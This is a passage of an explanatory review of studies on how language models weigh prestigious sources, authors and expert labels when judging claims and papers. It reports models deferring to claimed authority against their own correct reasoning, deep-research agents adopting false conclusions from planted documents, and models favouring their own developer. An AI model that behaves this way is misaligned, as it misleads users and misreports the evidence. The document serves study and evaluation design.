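To check whether four texts had given a misleading picture, Popov had three AI models write 90 more and tested each with eight filenames. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, a little over 60% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was only 18%, so most of the label's influence on that model depended on the particular text. If prestige works the same way, a test on ten papers could easily show a preference that would disappear or reverse with ten others.

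These scores are for writing quality, and most of the texts were not research, so the scores may not carry over to judgments of research papers. Popov mentions a more relevant study, Rospocher's *Author metadata affects large language model scores in scientific peer review* (2026), which found that an author's publication metrics and their institution's tier affect models' decisions.

How a model receives the label also matters. Popov put the filename in the prompt because the service he used to access the models removed the names of uploaded files. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, he compared this with real uploads. When the text and filename were in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the version labelled as Claude's work about 0.7 points higher than the unlabelled one. When Claude opened the text as a file, it scored the labelled version about 0.3 points lower. The comparison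 covered only one model and one text, and the upload setup also gave the model different tools and instructions. Even so, testing a byline in a prompt may not show how the same model treats a byline in an uploaded PDF.

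## Does a prestigious source make a model more likely to accept a single claim?

The effect depends on how much the sources differ. Models favour claims from a government agency over those from a social media user, and usually favour an expert over an anonymous assistant. But the largest test of journal rank found no consistent difference between leading and obscure journals. These experiments resemble evidence labelling more than paper scoring does, because the model has to judge whether a claim is true.

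### Leading and obscure journals

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts based on short claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. About half the claims are true. The researchers paired true and false claims with both real and invented citations, and showed every claim with no citation as well. Each invented citation gave an author's surname, a year and one of 480 publications, which the researchers had sorted into four tiers of prestige.

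Three small open models answered every prompt. Four others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, used the correct answers to judge which responses were wrong.

Each model's error rate differed by only 0.53 to 3.68 percentage points between the four tiers, and no model's error rate rose or fell steadily with prestige. This is evidence against a large effect of journal rank on accuracy, but rank could still affect whether a model accepts a claim.

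Suppose attributing a claim to a leading journal made a model 5 percentage points more likely to accept it, whether the claim was true or false. The model's error rate would rise by 5 points on false claims and fall by 5 points on true ones. Khurana and colleagues appear to combine equal numbers of true and false claims in each tier's results, so the two changes would cancel out. Separate acceptance rates for true and false claims would reveal the effect.

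Small effects would also be hard to detect in the 15,000-prompt sample. It contains roughly 1,900 invented citations per tier, so the highest and lowest tiers would typically differ by about two points by chance alone.

The experiment also varied only journals and surnames. A surname followed by "et al." rarely identifies a famous scientist, and the citations did not name laboratories. The comparison of journal tiers used only invented citations, so the journal's name might have had no effect when a model treated a citation as possibly fake. The model judge agreed well with human annotators on 1,500 responses, but it could not check whether a cited source existed or supported the claim.

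### Why a citation can hurt a true claim

Adding a citation, real or invented, raised the overall error rate of all seven models. The most striking increases came when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose from 17.6% with no citation to 37.3% with an invented one, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 32.1% to 47.1%. The increases across the seven models ranged from 3 to 22 points.

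This is surprising, because a citation should support the claim it accompanies. A model that deferred to citations would therefore reject fewer true claims.

Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors to authority pressure, but invented citations seem to have made three of the models more likely to reject any claim, true or false. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, the citations increased errors on true claims and reduced errors on false ones by about 7 to 14 points. A citation that looked wrong may have counted as evidence against the claim.

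Citations from the wrong field caused more errors in most comparisons, which fits this explanation. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims when the citation came from law and 35.7% when it came from another field. Models also made errors on 35% to 78% of true general-knowledge claims with invented citations, depending on the model, perhaps because an academic citation looks out of place beside an everyday fact. Even the "real" citations for these claims came from papers in other fields, because the original dataset had no academic citations for them.

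Scepticism can't explain the whole increase in errors, because Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models made more errors on false claims as well as true ones. The judge may also have marked responses wrong for repeating details of the invented source, even when they accepted a true claim.

### When two sources disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found much clearer preferences by giving models two sources that contradicted each other. They showed 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version was right. The researchers measured how much the choice changed when they named the sources:

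source preference = P(first version | sources named) − P(first version | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the first version a probability of 50% without sources. If that probability rises to 65% when a government registry supports the first version and a social media user supports the second, the model's preference for the registry is 15 points.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

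Presenting a model with conflicting claims can reveal a preference between sources that doesn't show when it sees a single cited claim. A model that already knows whether a claim is true has little use for the citation. Schuster and colleagues used fictional, equally plausible facts, so only their sources differed in a relevant way. Their measure also detects changes in probability too small to change the model's answer, as soft ratings do, whereas AuthorityBench counted only wrong answers.

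The sources also differed more in the conflict experiment, which compared different kinds of source, whereas AuthorityBench compared journals with other journals. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model could prefer a government registry to a stranger on social media and still treat most journals alike.

Preferring the registry is also reasonable when a reader has no other evidence. The models' response to repetition is harder to defend. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, under the same username, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version. The average preference moved by 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence. When two different users supported a single copy of the table, the average shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version. Repeating the text mattered more than adding a source.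 Models might similarly find a claim more credible when many websites copy it from one press release.

Using fictional sources keeps a real newspaper's reputation from affecting the results, but models' preferences among real sources may be less orderly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes models' source preferences as strong and sometimes irrational.

The source of a claim also affects whether newer models accept it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on questions the models had answered correctly. The researchers added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and credited it to the user, a neutral third party or a more credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim was credited to a credible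 source than when it was credited to the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

The size of the effect varied greatly. In a further test, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those the suggested answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. A low rate is not always better, because a model that rarely changes its answer also rejects good corrections.

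*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that suggested answers changed models' judgments much more when the prompt credited them to human experts than when it credited the same answers to friends or other language models. This happened even though the answers carried no information on average.

### The same argument from an expert

If models used reputation only to fill gaps in the evidence, an expert label should matter little when they can see the evidence and arguments. Tang and Lin (2026) tested this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* with yes-or-no questions that models could answer from an excerpt of a scientific abstract or a contract. After a model answered, the researchers asked again, saying that another assistant disagreed. They described this assistant either as a specialist in the field or only as another assistant, and used the same two-sentence argument in both cases.

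With the evidence and argument unchanged, the expert label made models slightly more likely to switch their answers. The increase was 4.8 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average increase for four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3).

Some weight for expertise is reasonable, since a specialist may read a difficult excerpt better. But a model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct. Switching improves accuracy only if:

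(share of wrong answers changed) ÷ (share of correct answers changed) > a ÷ (1 − a)

A model that starts with 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. GPT-4o-mini started with 91.8% accuracy, so it needed a ratio above 11. After receiving the expert's argument, it changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones, a ratio of only 2.5. The effect on accuracy was:

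(0.082 × 0.700) − (0.918 × 0.277) = −0.197

The model's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when a supposed expert disagreed with it. Accuracy was about 5 points higher when the same argument came from an anonymous assistant, so most of the drop came from the disagreement itself.

An expert label doesn't always make a model more likely to change its answer. When the other assistant gave the opposite answer without an argument, Gemini 2.0 Flash switched 1.9 points less often if that assistant was labeled an expert than if it was anonymous. Gemini was also more accurate with the expert label. Tang and Lin suggest that the mention of a specialist may have prompted it to reread the excerpt.

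The source may matter most when the evidence is weak. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models' views on 12 health claims. They combined four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The models barely changed their views on clearly false claims, but changed them more on claims that were overstated or too absolute. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source was enough to produce larger changes. Each model wrote the counterclaims used to challenge it, so differences between models may partly reflect how persuasive their counterclaims were.

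### When a source fits the claim

A source can also matter because it suits the content of a claim, regardless of the source's standing. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) adapted an experiment on the "Einstein effect", people's tendency to find obscure statements more credible when they come from a scientist. In the original study, 10,195 people in 24 countries rated impressive-sounding but meaningless New Age statements credited to either a scientist or a spiritual leader.

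People rated the scientist's statements 4.34 and the spiritual leader's 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 7. Guan gave six models the profiles of 301 participants and asked the models to answer as those people. Guan also wrote equally meaningless statements with the same sentence structure but physics vocabulary. The table shows the scientist's rating minus the spiritual leader's.

| Who gave the ratings | New Age wording | Physics wording |
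|---|---|---|
| People | +0.64 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | +1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.32 | +0.64 |
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | +0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.05 | +1.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.42 | +1.61 |

Four models reversed the human preference on the New Age statements, and the other two rated the sources about equally. When the models answered as themselves, all six favoured the spiritual leader. With the physics wording, every model in the table favoured the scientist. The spiritual leader's ratings fell, while the scientist's changed much less.

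The models seem to have rated a statement higher when it was something its source might say. A fixed ranking of scientists and spiritual leaders can't explain this reversal, because only the vocabulary changed. A mismatch between claim and source may also explain why AuthorityBench's legal claims did worse with citations from other fields. But Guan used only two statements of each type, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

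Guan also found that a good record in one field did not carry over to every other field. In a story about a village, one forecaster correctly predicted the river's level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. The two then explained other events. When the explanations involved natural causes, five of the six models gave the better forecaster's 18 to 30 points more credence, out of 100, than the other's. When they involved spirits, the advantage was at most 6 points.

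The models gave spiritual explanations almost no initial credence, which might have left little room for a difference. When Guan asked them to answer as residents of a village that believed in spirits, their initial credence rose, but the gap remained in four of those five models.

Swapping the name on a claim can change the author's relevant expertise as well as their prestige. If a famous physicist's name replaces an unknown biologist's on a claim about cells, the author's fame rises but their expertise in the subject falls. The two effects on the model's judgment could cancel out, so a tester should choose authors from the same field.

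### Sources a model finds while researching

The apparent publisher of a document also affects systems that search the web many times and write long reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents among the sources available to such systems for 100 research tasks. All the documents for a task supported the same false conclusion. They varied the apparent publisher and told the model that wrote the documents to keep the writing equally good. They tested two open-source systems, each with three language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table shows how often the final report adopted the false conclusion.

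| Apparent publisher | Open-source systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Leading research institute or journal | 61.0% | 54% |
| Regional institute or trade journal | 57.7% | 46% |
| Personal blog, forum or hobbyist group | 46.2% | 8% |

Without planted documents, the open-source systems never adopted the false conclusions.

How prestigious a research institution is seems to matter less than whether the source is an institution or a blog. For the open-source systems, replacing a leading publisher with a regional one lowered adoption by only 3.3 points, and two of the six combinations of system and model showed a slight increase. Gemini's adoption dropped 8 points between the top two levels, which could be chance with 100 tasks, but its fall to 8% at the lowest level is too large to be chance.

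A mismatch between format and source may explain part of the larger drop. Every document in this comparison was written as an academic paper, so those at the lowest level were formal papers that seemed to come from blogs and forums, which a reader might reasonably find odd.

In the open-source systems, a document's format had a larger effect than its publisher. The systems adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. However, Zhu and colleagues asked for papers of 1,200 to 2,000 words and posts of 120 to 300, so the papers may have been more persuasive because they contained more detail. The institutions were also invented, but some had names such as "MIT Quantum Simulation Center", so the results may partly reflect the standing of real universities.

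### AI laboratories and a model's own developer

No published experiment appears to have credited the same research claim to different AI laboratories, or to a model's own developer.

The closest evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a study in which coding agents chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but they were randomly credited to two Claude models and two GPT models. On questions about mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. An unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over Claude Opus 3 on general questions but not on proofs.

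Both agents also favoured labels that named more capable models, which resembles a preference for prestige. This could partly explain why each agent preferred its own developer's models, if it considered them better. But when Betley and colleagues asked the models behind the agents to rate the labelled models' capabilities, the ratings did not match the agents' choices between Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o.

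A company's name can also affect how a model presents research even when the company is not the source. In another test, users considering a less interesting job asked for studies on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured the new job more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic.

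Models may be more likely to doubt bad news about their developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examined models' answers about supplied news stories on companies' controversies. A keyword search flagged possible doubts about whether the story was genuine in 22% of Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. But Anthropic was the subject of these stories, not their source, so the difference doesn't show how the models would treat Anthropic's own claims.

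Testing this would require models from several developers to judge the same claim, attributed to each developer in turn. If every model favoured the same developer, prestige would be the likely cause, but if each favoured its own, that would suggest a bias based on affiliation.

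## Where does a model's preference for prestigious sources come from?

The preference most likely comes from the text that models learn from, in which famous universities and journals appear alongside praise, prizes and citations. The evidence for this is piecemeal and comes from different models doing different tasks.

### What models associate with a famous university

Howell and colleagues looked for these associations by having GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, invent five CVs for each of the 1,600 combinations of name, university and field from their review experiment. The model first generated details such as the person's rank, tenure status (whether the post is permanent) and number of publications, then added citation figures and individual papers.

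In the resulting 8,000 CVs, academics at Harvard and Stanford averaged 39 publications, compared with 15 for those at the two less famous universities. They also had almost four times as many citations, and their odds of having tenure were about 26 times as high. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive universities, according to national figures that Howell and colleagues cite. The model reversed this pattern, which it would not have done if it had learned accurate facts about academic careers. It seems to have linked prestige with success of every kind.

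The size of the tenure gap is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports tenure for 31% of the women and 55% of the men, but its publication averages imply that only about a quarter of all the profiles had tenure.

The prompts also weaken the result because they stated whether each university had high or low prestige and asked for realistic details to match, so the model didn't need to associate Harvard with anything. GPT-4.1-nano wrote the CVs, but GPT-4o-mini had reviewed the papers, so the link between the CVs and the review scores is only suggestive. Asking GPT-4o-mini to write CVs without the prestige labels would address both problems.

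Models seem to learn during training to prefer certain kinds of source, as well as particular names. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred newspapers with larger circulations even though the newspapers were fictional, so associations with particular names can't be the whole explanation.

### How training can teach a model to trust a source

Models are trained to predict text, and a model can predict better if it learns more from sources whose statements agree with the rest of its training text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn to do this without anyone telling it which sources are reliable.

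Researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings such as "xyz". They then trained a small language model on questions and answers about these strings, mixed with definitions linking each string to a famous person. Every definition carried one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

Next, the researchers trained the model on new definitions with no questions attached. When they tested it afterwards, it did better on questions about strings whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Its earlier training with the tags had changed how much it learned from new statements. The effect was small but was larger in larger models. On a more direct test, the model did better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

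Models might learn to trust prestigious journals in the same way, but a source can agree with other text and still be wrong. If newspapers and encyclopedias often repeat a famous university's claims, learning those claims will help a model predict a lot of text even when they are false. The experiment also measured what a model learned during training, whereas a model reviewing a paper reads the byline in its prompt. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce trust in a source, but not that this trust is why models give Harvard papers higher scores.

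### Has later training left prestige alone?

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid unwanted behaviour, which is called post-training. Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training may have reduced bias by gender and race but not by prestige. They point out that the effects of gender and race in such experiments are often small and sometimes reversed, while the preference for prestigious universities is more consistent. Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training hides preferences that are visible in soft ratings.

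Neither team tested this hypothesis, and Howell and colleagues' data suggest a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. If a model's scores followed its associations, the groups most disadvantaged in the CVs should also be the most disadvantaged in the reviews. The table compares the two, using percentages calculated from the published estimates.

| Comparison | Publications in the invented CVs | GPT-4o-mini's score as editor |
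|---|---|---|
| Less famous university vs famous one | −63% | −1.0% |
| Women vs men | −17% | −0.2% |
| Black vs white authors | −21% | −0.2% |
| Hispanic vs white authors | −22% | 0.0% |
| Asian vs white authors | −31% | +0.1% |

The score penalties for women and Black authors are about as large as the CVs would predict. On a logarithmic scale, which suits percentage differences, the publication gap and score penalty for women are each about a fifth as large as those for universities. Gender may therefore affect scores less than prestige does simply because the model's associations with gender are weaker.

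The results for Hispanic and Asian authors do not fit this explanation, because these authors have fewer publications in the CVs but receive no penalty in the scores. Post-training could have removed a penalty for these two groups. But the comparison is rough, since it combines results from two models and the CV prompts stated each person's gender and race.

Developers of open models often publish the versions from before and after post-training. Researchers could test the hypothesis by running the same attribution swaps on both versions, changing the university in one set of swaps and the author's gender in another. If the hypothesis is right, post-training should shrink the gender gap but not the university gap. If the university gap grew instead, post-training would be one source of the preference. Models that haven't had post-training follow instructions poorly, so the researchers would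 need to give them the beginning of a review and compare soft ratings.

### What models write about affiliations

Some models mention the author's university in their reviews, or in the reasoning they write before giving a rating. In a study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote that a University of Lagos affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". It gave the paper a 6 with that affiliation and an 8 with a Peking University affiliation.

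QwQ 32B often praised strong affiliations, but this praise did not reliably come with a higher score. The table shows what it wrote about five versions of the same computer vision paper.

| Stated university | Remark about the university | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (CMU) | "so that's a good sign" | 8 |
| MIT | "so that's a good sign, but I need to focus on the content" | 7 |
| Rostock | "so that's a credible institution" | 8 |
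| Savannah State | "maybe it's their first top-tier submission?" | 8 |
| Lagos | none quoted | 7 |

A model can also write that the affiliation shouldn't matter and still give a lower score. QwQ wrote that another paper's Savannah State affiliation "shouldn't affect the review", then rated the paper 7, compared with 8 for the version from Tsinghua University. A model can also favour a university without mentioning it. Gemini had the largest gap in hard ratings of the nine models, but its reviews never referred to a strong affiliation.

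Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose these excerpts to illustrate differences in ratings, and they do not report how often the models mentioned an affiliation. So the excerpts can't show how much of the overall gap comes from reasons the models state. A tester could check this by keeping a model's written review fixed and changing only the byline above the paper. If the rating still changed, the byline would be affecting it directly, not only through the written comments.

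In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) give a clearer example of written reasoning that fails to explain a verdict. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, a medical exam question about a diabetic patient. The model worked out the right test results and chose the matching answer. When the prompt added that a qualified physician preferred a different answer, the model wrote the same correct reasoning but chose the physician's answer, which contradicted it.

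### Changing a model's internal signals

A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which updates the model's activations, the numbers that carry information through it. Researchers can record these numbers, change them and see whether the model's judgment changes. This gives stronger evidence of what caused the judgment than the model's own explanation does.

Joswin and colleagues gave three small models medical exam questions along with suggested answers. A wrong suggestion attributed to a physician reduced accuracy from about 60% to between 15% and 34%, while the same suggestion attributed to a first-year student had almost no effect. The researchers then took questions on which the physician's suggestion had changed the model's answer and measured how it had altered the activations at one late layer. When they added each difference to a run of the same question without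 any suggestion, the model switched to the physician's answer in 63% to 82% of cases.

When the researchers averaged these differences over all the questions and added the average instead, at most 7% of answers switched. They conclude that the models have no general signal for trusting a source more. But the physician suggested A on some questions and B, C or D on others, so averaging may have cancelled out the differences. The models could still have a general signal as well as information about which answer to choose.

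Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, report evidence for such a signal. They tested 11 models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine and found that the models generally followed suggestions from higher-ranked people more. For one DeepSeek model, a wrong suggestion from a physician lowered accuracy on a medical exam by 36 percentage points, compared with 2 points for one from a first-year student.

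One study looked for a signal of expertise by comparing a model's activations on correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, with no author stated. Subtracting the average difference from the model's activations made it more accurate when a stated expert gave it a wrong answer. The model may therefore represent expert writing and expert job titles in partly the same way.

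### Inside a model's trust in news brands

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026), a study of news brands, gives the most detailed account of how a source affects a model internally. Liao and Cao tested vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked the models, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?"

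For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the study's main model, the probability of "yes" rather than "no" ranged from 99.8% for *The New York Times* to 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated closely with a professional ranking (0.88), although the model rated the *Daily Mail* too highly.

Liao and Cao first checked where in the model they could detect an outlet's reputation. A simple statistical test separated trusted from distrusted outlets at every layer, including the first. This showed only that the outlets' names differed, not that the model used their reputations to answer.

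To test for a cause, they copied activations from one run into another:

1. They showed the model an article under the *Daily Mail*'s name and recorded the activations at one layer.
2. They showed it the same article, in the same layout, under the *National Enquirer*'s name.
3. During this second run, they replaced the activations at that layer with the recorded ones.
4. They checked how far the answer moved towards the one for the *Daily Mail*, then repeated the process for each layer.

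Only the outlet's name differed between the two runs, so any change in the answer after copying activations from one run to the other had to come from information about the outlet. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% of the model's 28 layers. At layer 19, it moved the answer about a third of the way from "no" to "yes", and by layer 21 it changed the answer to "yes". A model from another developer showed the same pattern at a similar relative depth. However, the researchers replaced activations only at the last position in the prompt, so the model may compute the outlet's credibility in earlier layers at other positions and use it for the answer only at layer 19.

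Liao and Cao also identified a pattern of activations linked to low credibility and strengthened it when the model read badly sourced articles from trusted outlets. This narrowed the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets by 41%. Any change that made the trusted outlets seem less credible would have narrowed the gap, but the pattern also affected seven outlets they had not used to find it, so it seems to represent credibility in general rather than a few memorised names.

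Training may affect how strong these preferences are more than model size does. An outlet's name changed one model's answers almost five times as much as another's, though both had about seven billion parameters. Liao and Cao attribute this gap mainly to the models' training text, but the models also differed in other ways.

When Liao and Cao asked the model about the news source, the outlet's name affected its answers 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's sourcing did, which is reasonable for a question about the source. When they asked whether the article cited specific people, records or figures, the model's answers depended on the article, and the outlet's name had almost no effect. Their conclusion that the model trusts the outlet over the evidence therefore goes too far.

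A model can also judge a source's reliability correctly but give that judgment the wrong weight. Guan describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that uses real news sites to test judging and weighting separately.

These internal studies used exam questions and news articles, not research papers. The author's name also made little difference to credibility in most of the models that Liao and Cao tested, so the results for news outlets may not carry over to scientists. But the copying method would suit research papers. A researcher could record a model's activations while it scores the Harvard version of a paper, then copy them into its run on the Bridgewater State version. This could show the layer at which the score begins to rise.

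## How can a test show whether an "established" label follows the evidence?

A tester has to change the evidence as well as the source, because changing the source alone can't show whether the model took the evidence into account. A model that called every claim "established" would show no source sensitivity, but its labels would be uninformative. Alharbi's null result is similarly hard to interpret because the models gave clear rejects and clear accepts nearly the same scores.

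### Crossing the source with the evidence

The tester writes four versions of each claim, one for each combination of a famous or unknown author with strong or weak evidence. Suppose the claim is that a new training method helps people remember names. The weak version describes one study of 40 people. The strong version adds four larger studies in which other teams found the same effect. At each level of evidence, the famous and unknown versions differ only in who wrote the original study.

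The other teams should stay anonymous. If the strong version mentioned a replication at Stanford, it would add prestige along with evidence.

Only the strong version should be labeled "established", because a name isn't independent confirmation. A model's actual labels could follow any of four patterns, shown here with invented percentages of claims it calls "established".

| What the label follows | Strong evidence, famous author | Strong evidence, unknown author | Weak evidence, famous author | Weak evidence, unknown author |
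|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 90% | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| Source only | 90% | 15% | 90% | 15% |
| Both | 90% | 78% | 40% | 15% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Swapping the author makes no difference in the top or bottom row, so we can distinguish those two models only by changing the evidence. The model in the bottom row might be guessing or relying on what it learned about each claim in training.

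### A worked example

The rest of this example uses the "both" row and is also invented. A tester prepares all four versions of 200 claims, and the model gives each version one label.

| Share labelled "established" | Famous author | Unknown author | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Weak evidence | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Effect of the evidence | 50 points | 63 points | |

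Each sensitivity is the average of two differences:

evidence sensitivity = (50 + 63) ÷ 2 = 56.5 points

source sensitivity = (12 + 25) ÷ 2 = 18.5 points

The evidence matters about three times as much as the name here. That ratio depends on the materials as well as the model. If the weak version described three studies instead of one, evidence sensitivity would probably fall, and the name would look more important by comparison.

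The famous name makes the model more accurate on strong claims and less accurate on weak ones. Overall, the model is right about whether a claim is established 81.5% of the time with the unknown author and 75% with the famous one. The 6.5-point difference understates how much the name changes the labels, because the two effects partly cancel out. Khurana and colleagues crossed true and false claims with real and invented citations, but similar cancellation may have hidden an effect in their comparison of journal tiers.

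The famous name has a larger effect when the evidence is weak, partly because the label rate has more room to rise. With strong evidence, the unknown author already gets the label 78% of the time, so a famous name can add at most 22 percentage points. In odds, which allow a fairer comparison, the famous name multiplies the odds of the label by 2.5 when the evidence is strong and by 3.8 when it is weak, so the difference remains but is less striking.

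The choice of scale also matters in real data. Liao and Cao attributed well-sourced and poorly sourced versions of the same articles to both trusted and distrusted news outlets. A trusted name raised the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the model would call the source credible by nearly equal amounts, 5.9 with good sourcing and 5.8 with poor sourcing. In probabilities, however, the increases are roughly 72 and 81 percentage points. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

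### Counting the labels that change

The percentages don't show how many individual labels changed. If 56 of the 200 weak-evidence claims become "established" under the famous name and 6 lose that label, the net change is 50 claims, or 25 percentage points, even though 62 labels changed.

McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be chance. It ignores the claims that kept their label and compares the numbers that moved in each direction:

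(56 − 6)² ÷ (56 + 6) = 2,500 ÷ 62 ≈ 40

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the name made no difference, a value of 40 or more would occur less than once in a billion tests. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 18 to 32 points.

A test with 200 claims could easily miss an effect as small as the effect most universities have on paper scores. If only 20 labels changed, at least 15 would have to move in the same direction for the result to be statistically significant. If 10% of labels change between conditions, a test needs about 2,000 claims for an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of two percentage points.

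A tester who runs each version of the 200 claims ten times can use each claim's most common label across the repeats. Counting the repeats as 2,000 separate claims would make McNemar's statistic about ten times as large, even though the test still covers only 200 claims.

### Why "contested" is not a midpoint

"Speculative" means that researchers have not tested a claim enough, whereas "contested" means that their results or judgments conflict. A claim can have a lot of evidence behind it and still be contested, so a test should not score the labels as speculative = 1, contested = 2 and established = 3 and then compare averages.

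The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, rates its confidence in a statement by the quality and quantity of the evidence and by the agreement among experts, as *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) explains. It combines the two into one rating, so "medium confidence" could mean that there are few studies or many conflicting ones.

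A table of label changes keeps this information. Here is one for the 200 weak-evidence claims in the example.

| Label with unknown author | Speculative with famous author | Contested with famous author | Established with famous author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 80 | 6 | 38 |
| Contested | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Established | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The average score rises from 1.53 to 1.93 under the famous name. It would rise by the same amount if 80 claims moved from "speculative" to "contested" and nothing else changed. In that case, the famous name would have led the model to report disagreements that don't exist, without leading it to label any more claims "established".

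The model should not label any of these claims "contested", because it was given one weak study and no conflicting results. To test whether a model uses "contested" correctly, the tester can add a version in which several good studies disagree. The famous author should appear on each side equally often, to show whether the model treats the dispute as settled in that author's favour.

### Keeping the tone fixed

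Authors tend to describe strong evidence more confidently, so the strong and weak versions can easily differ in tone as well as substance. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much tone can matter. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in a confident style and in a cautious one, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six other models then reviewed each version separately.

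| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

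All six models scored the confident versions higher, by an average of 0.1 to 0.8 points out of 10. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision, but only because they scored nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold. In Macharla Vasu's earlier experiment with different models, a strong affiliation added at most about 0.2 points, so an uncontrolled difference in tone could affect scores more than a university's name does.

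Most of the effect seems to come from models giving cautious wording lower scores. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions such as "may" and "suggests" per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them.

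Part of this penalty may be justified, because "the method may improve accuracy" is a different claim from "the method improves accuracy", and an author's caution can be a sign of real doubts about the data. On an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals, the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the confident versions scored 0.965. Removing the hedging and emphatic expressions raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935.

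A weaker claim is easier to establish, so a test of evidence labels should use exactly the same wording for the claim in every version. The tester should also check that the strong and weak evidence summaries contain similar numbers of hedges. In Liao and Cao's study, the poorly sourced articles used sensational language as well as anonymous sources, so part of the measured evidence effect may come from tone.

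### Changing the substance of the evidence

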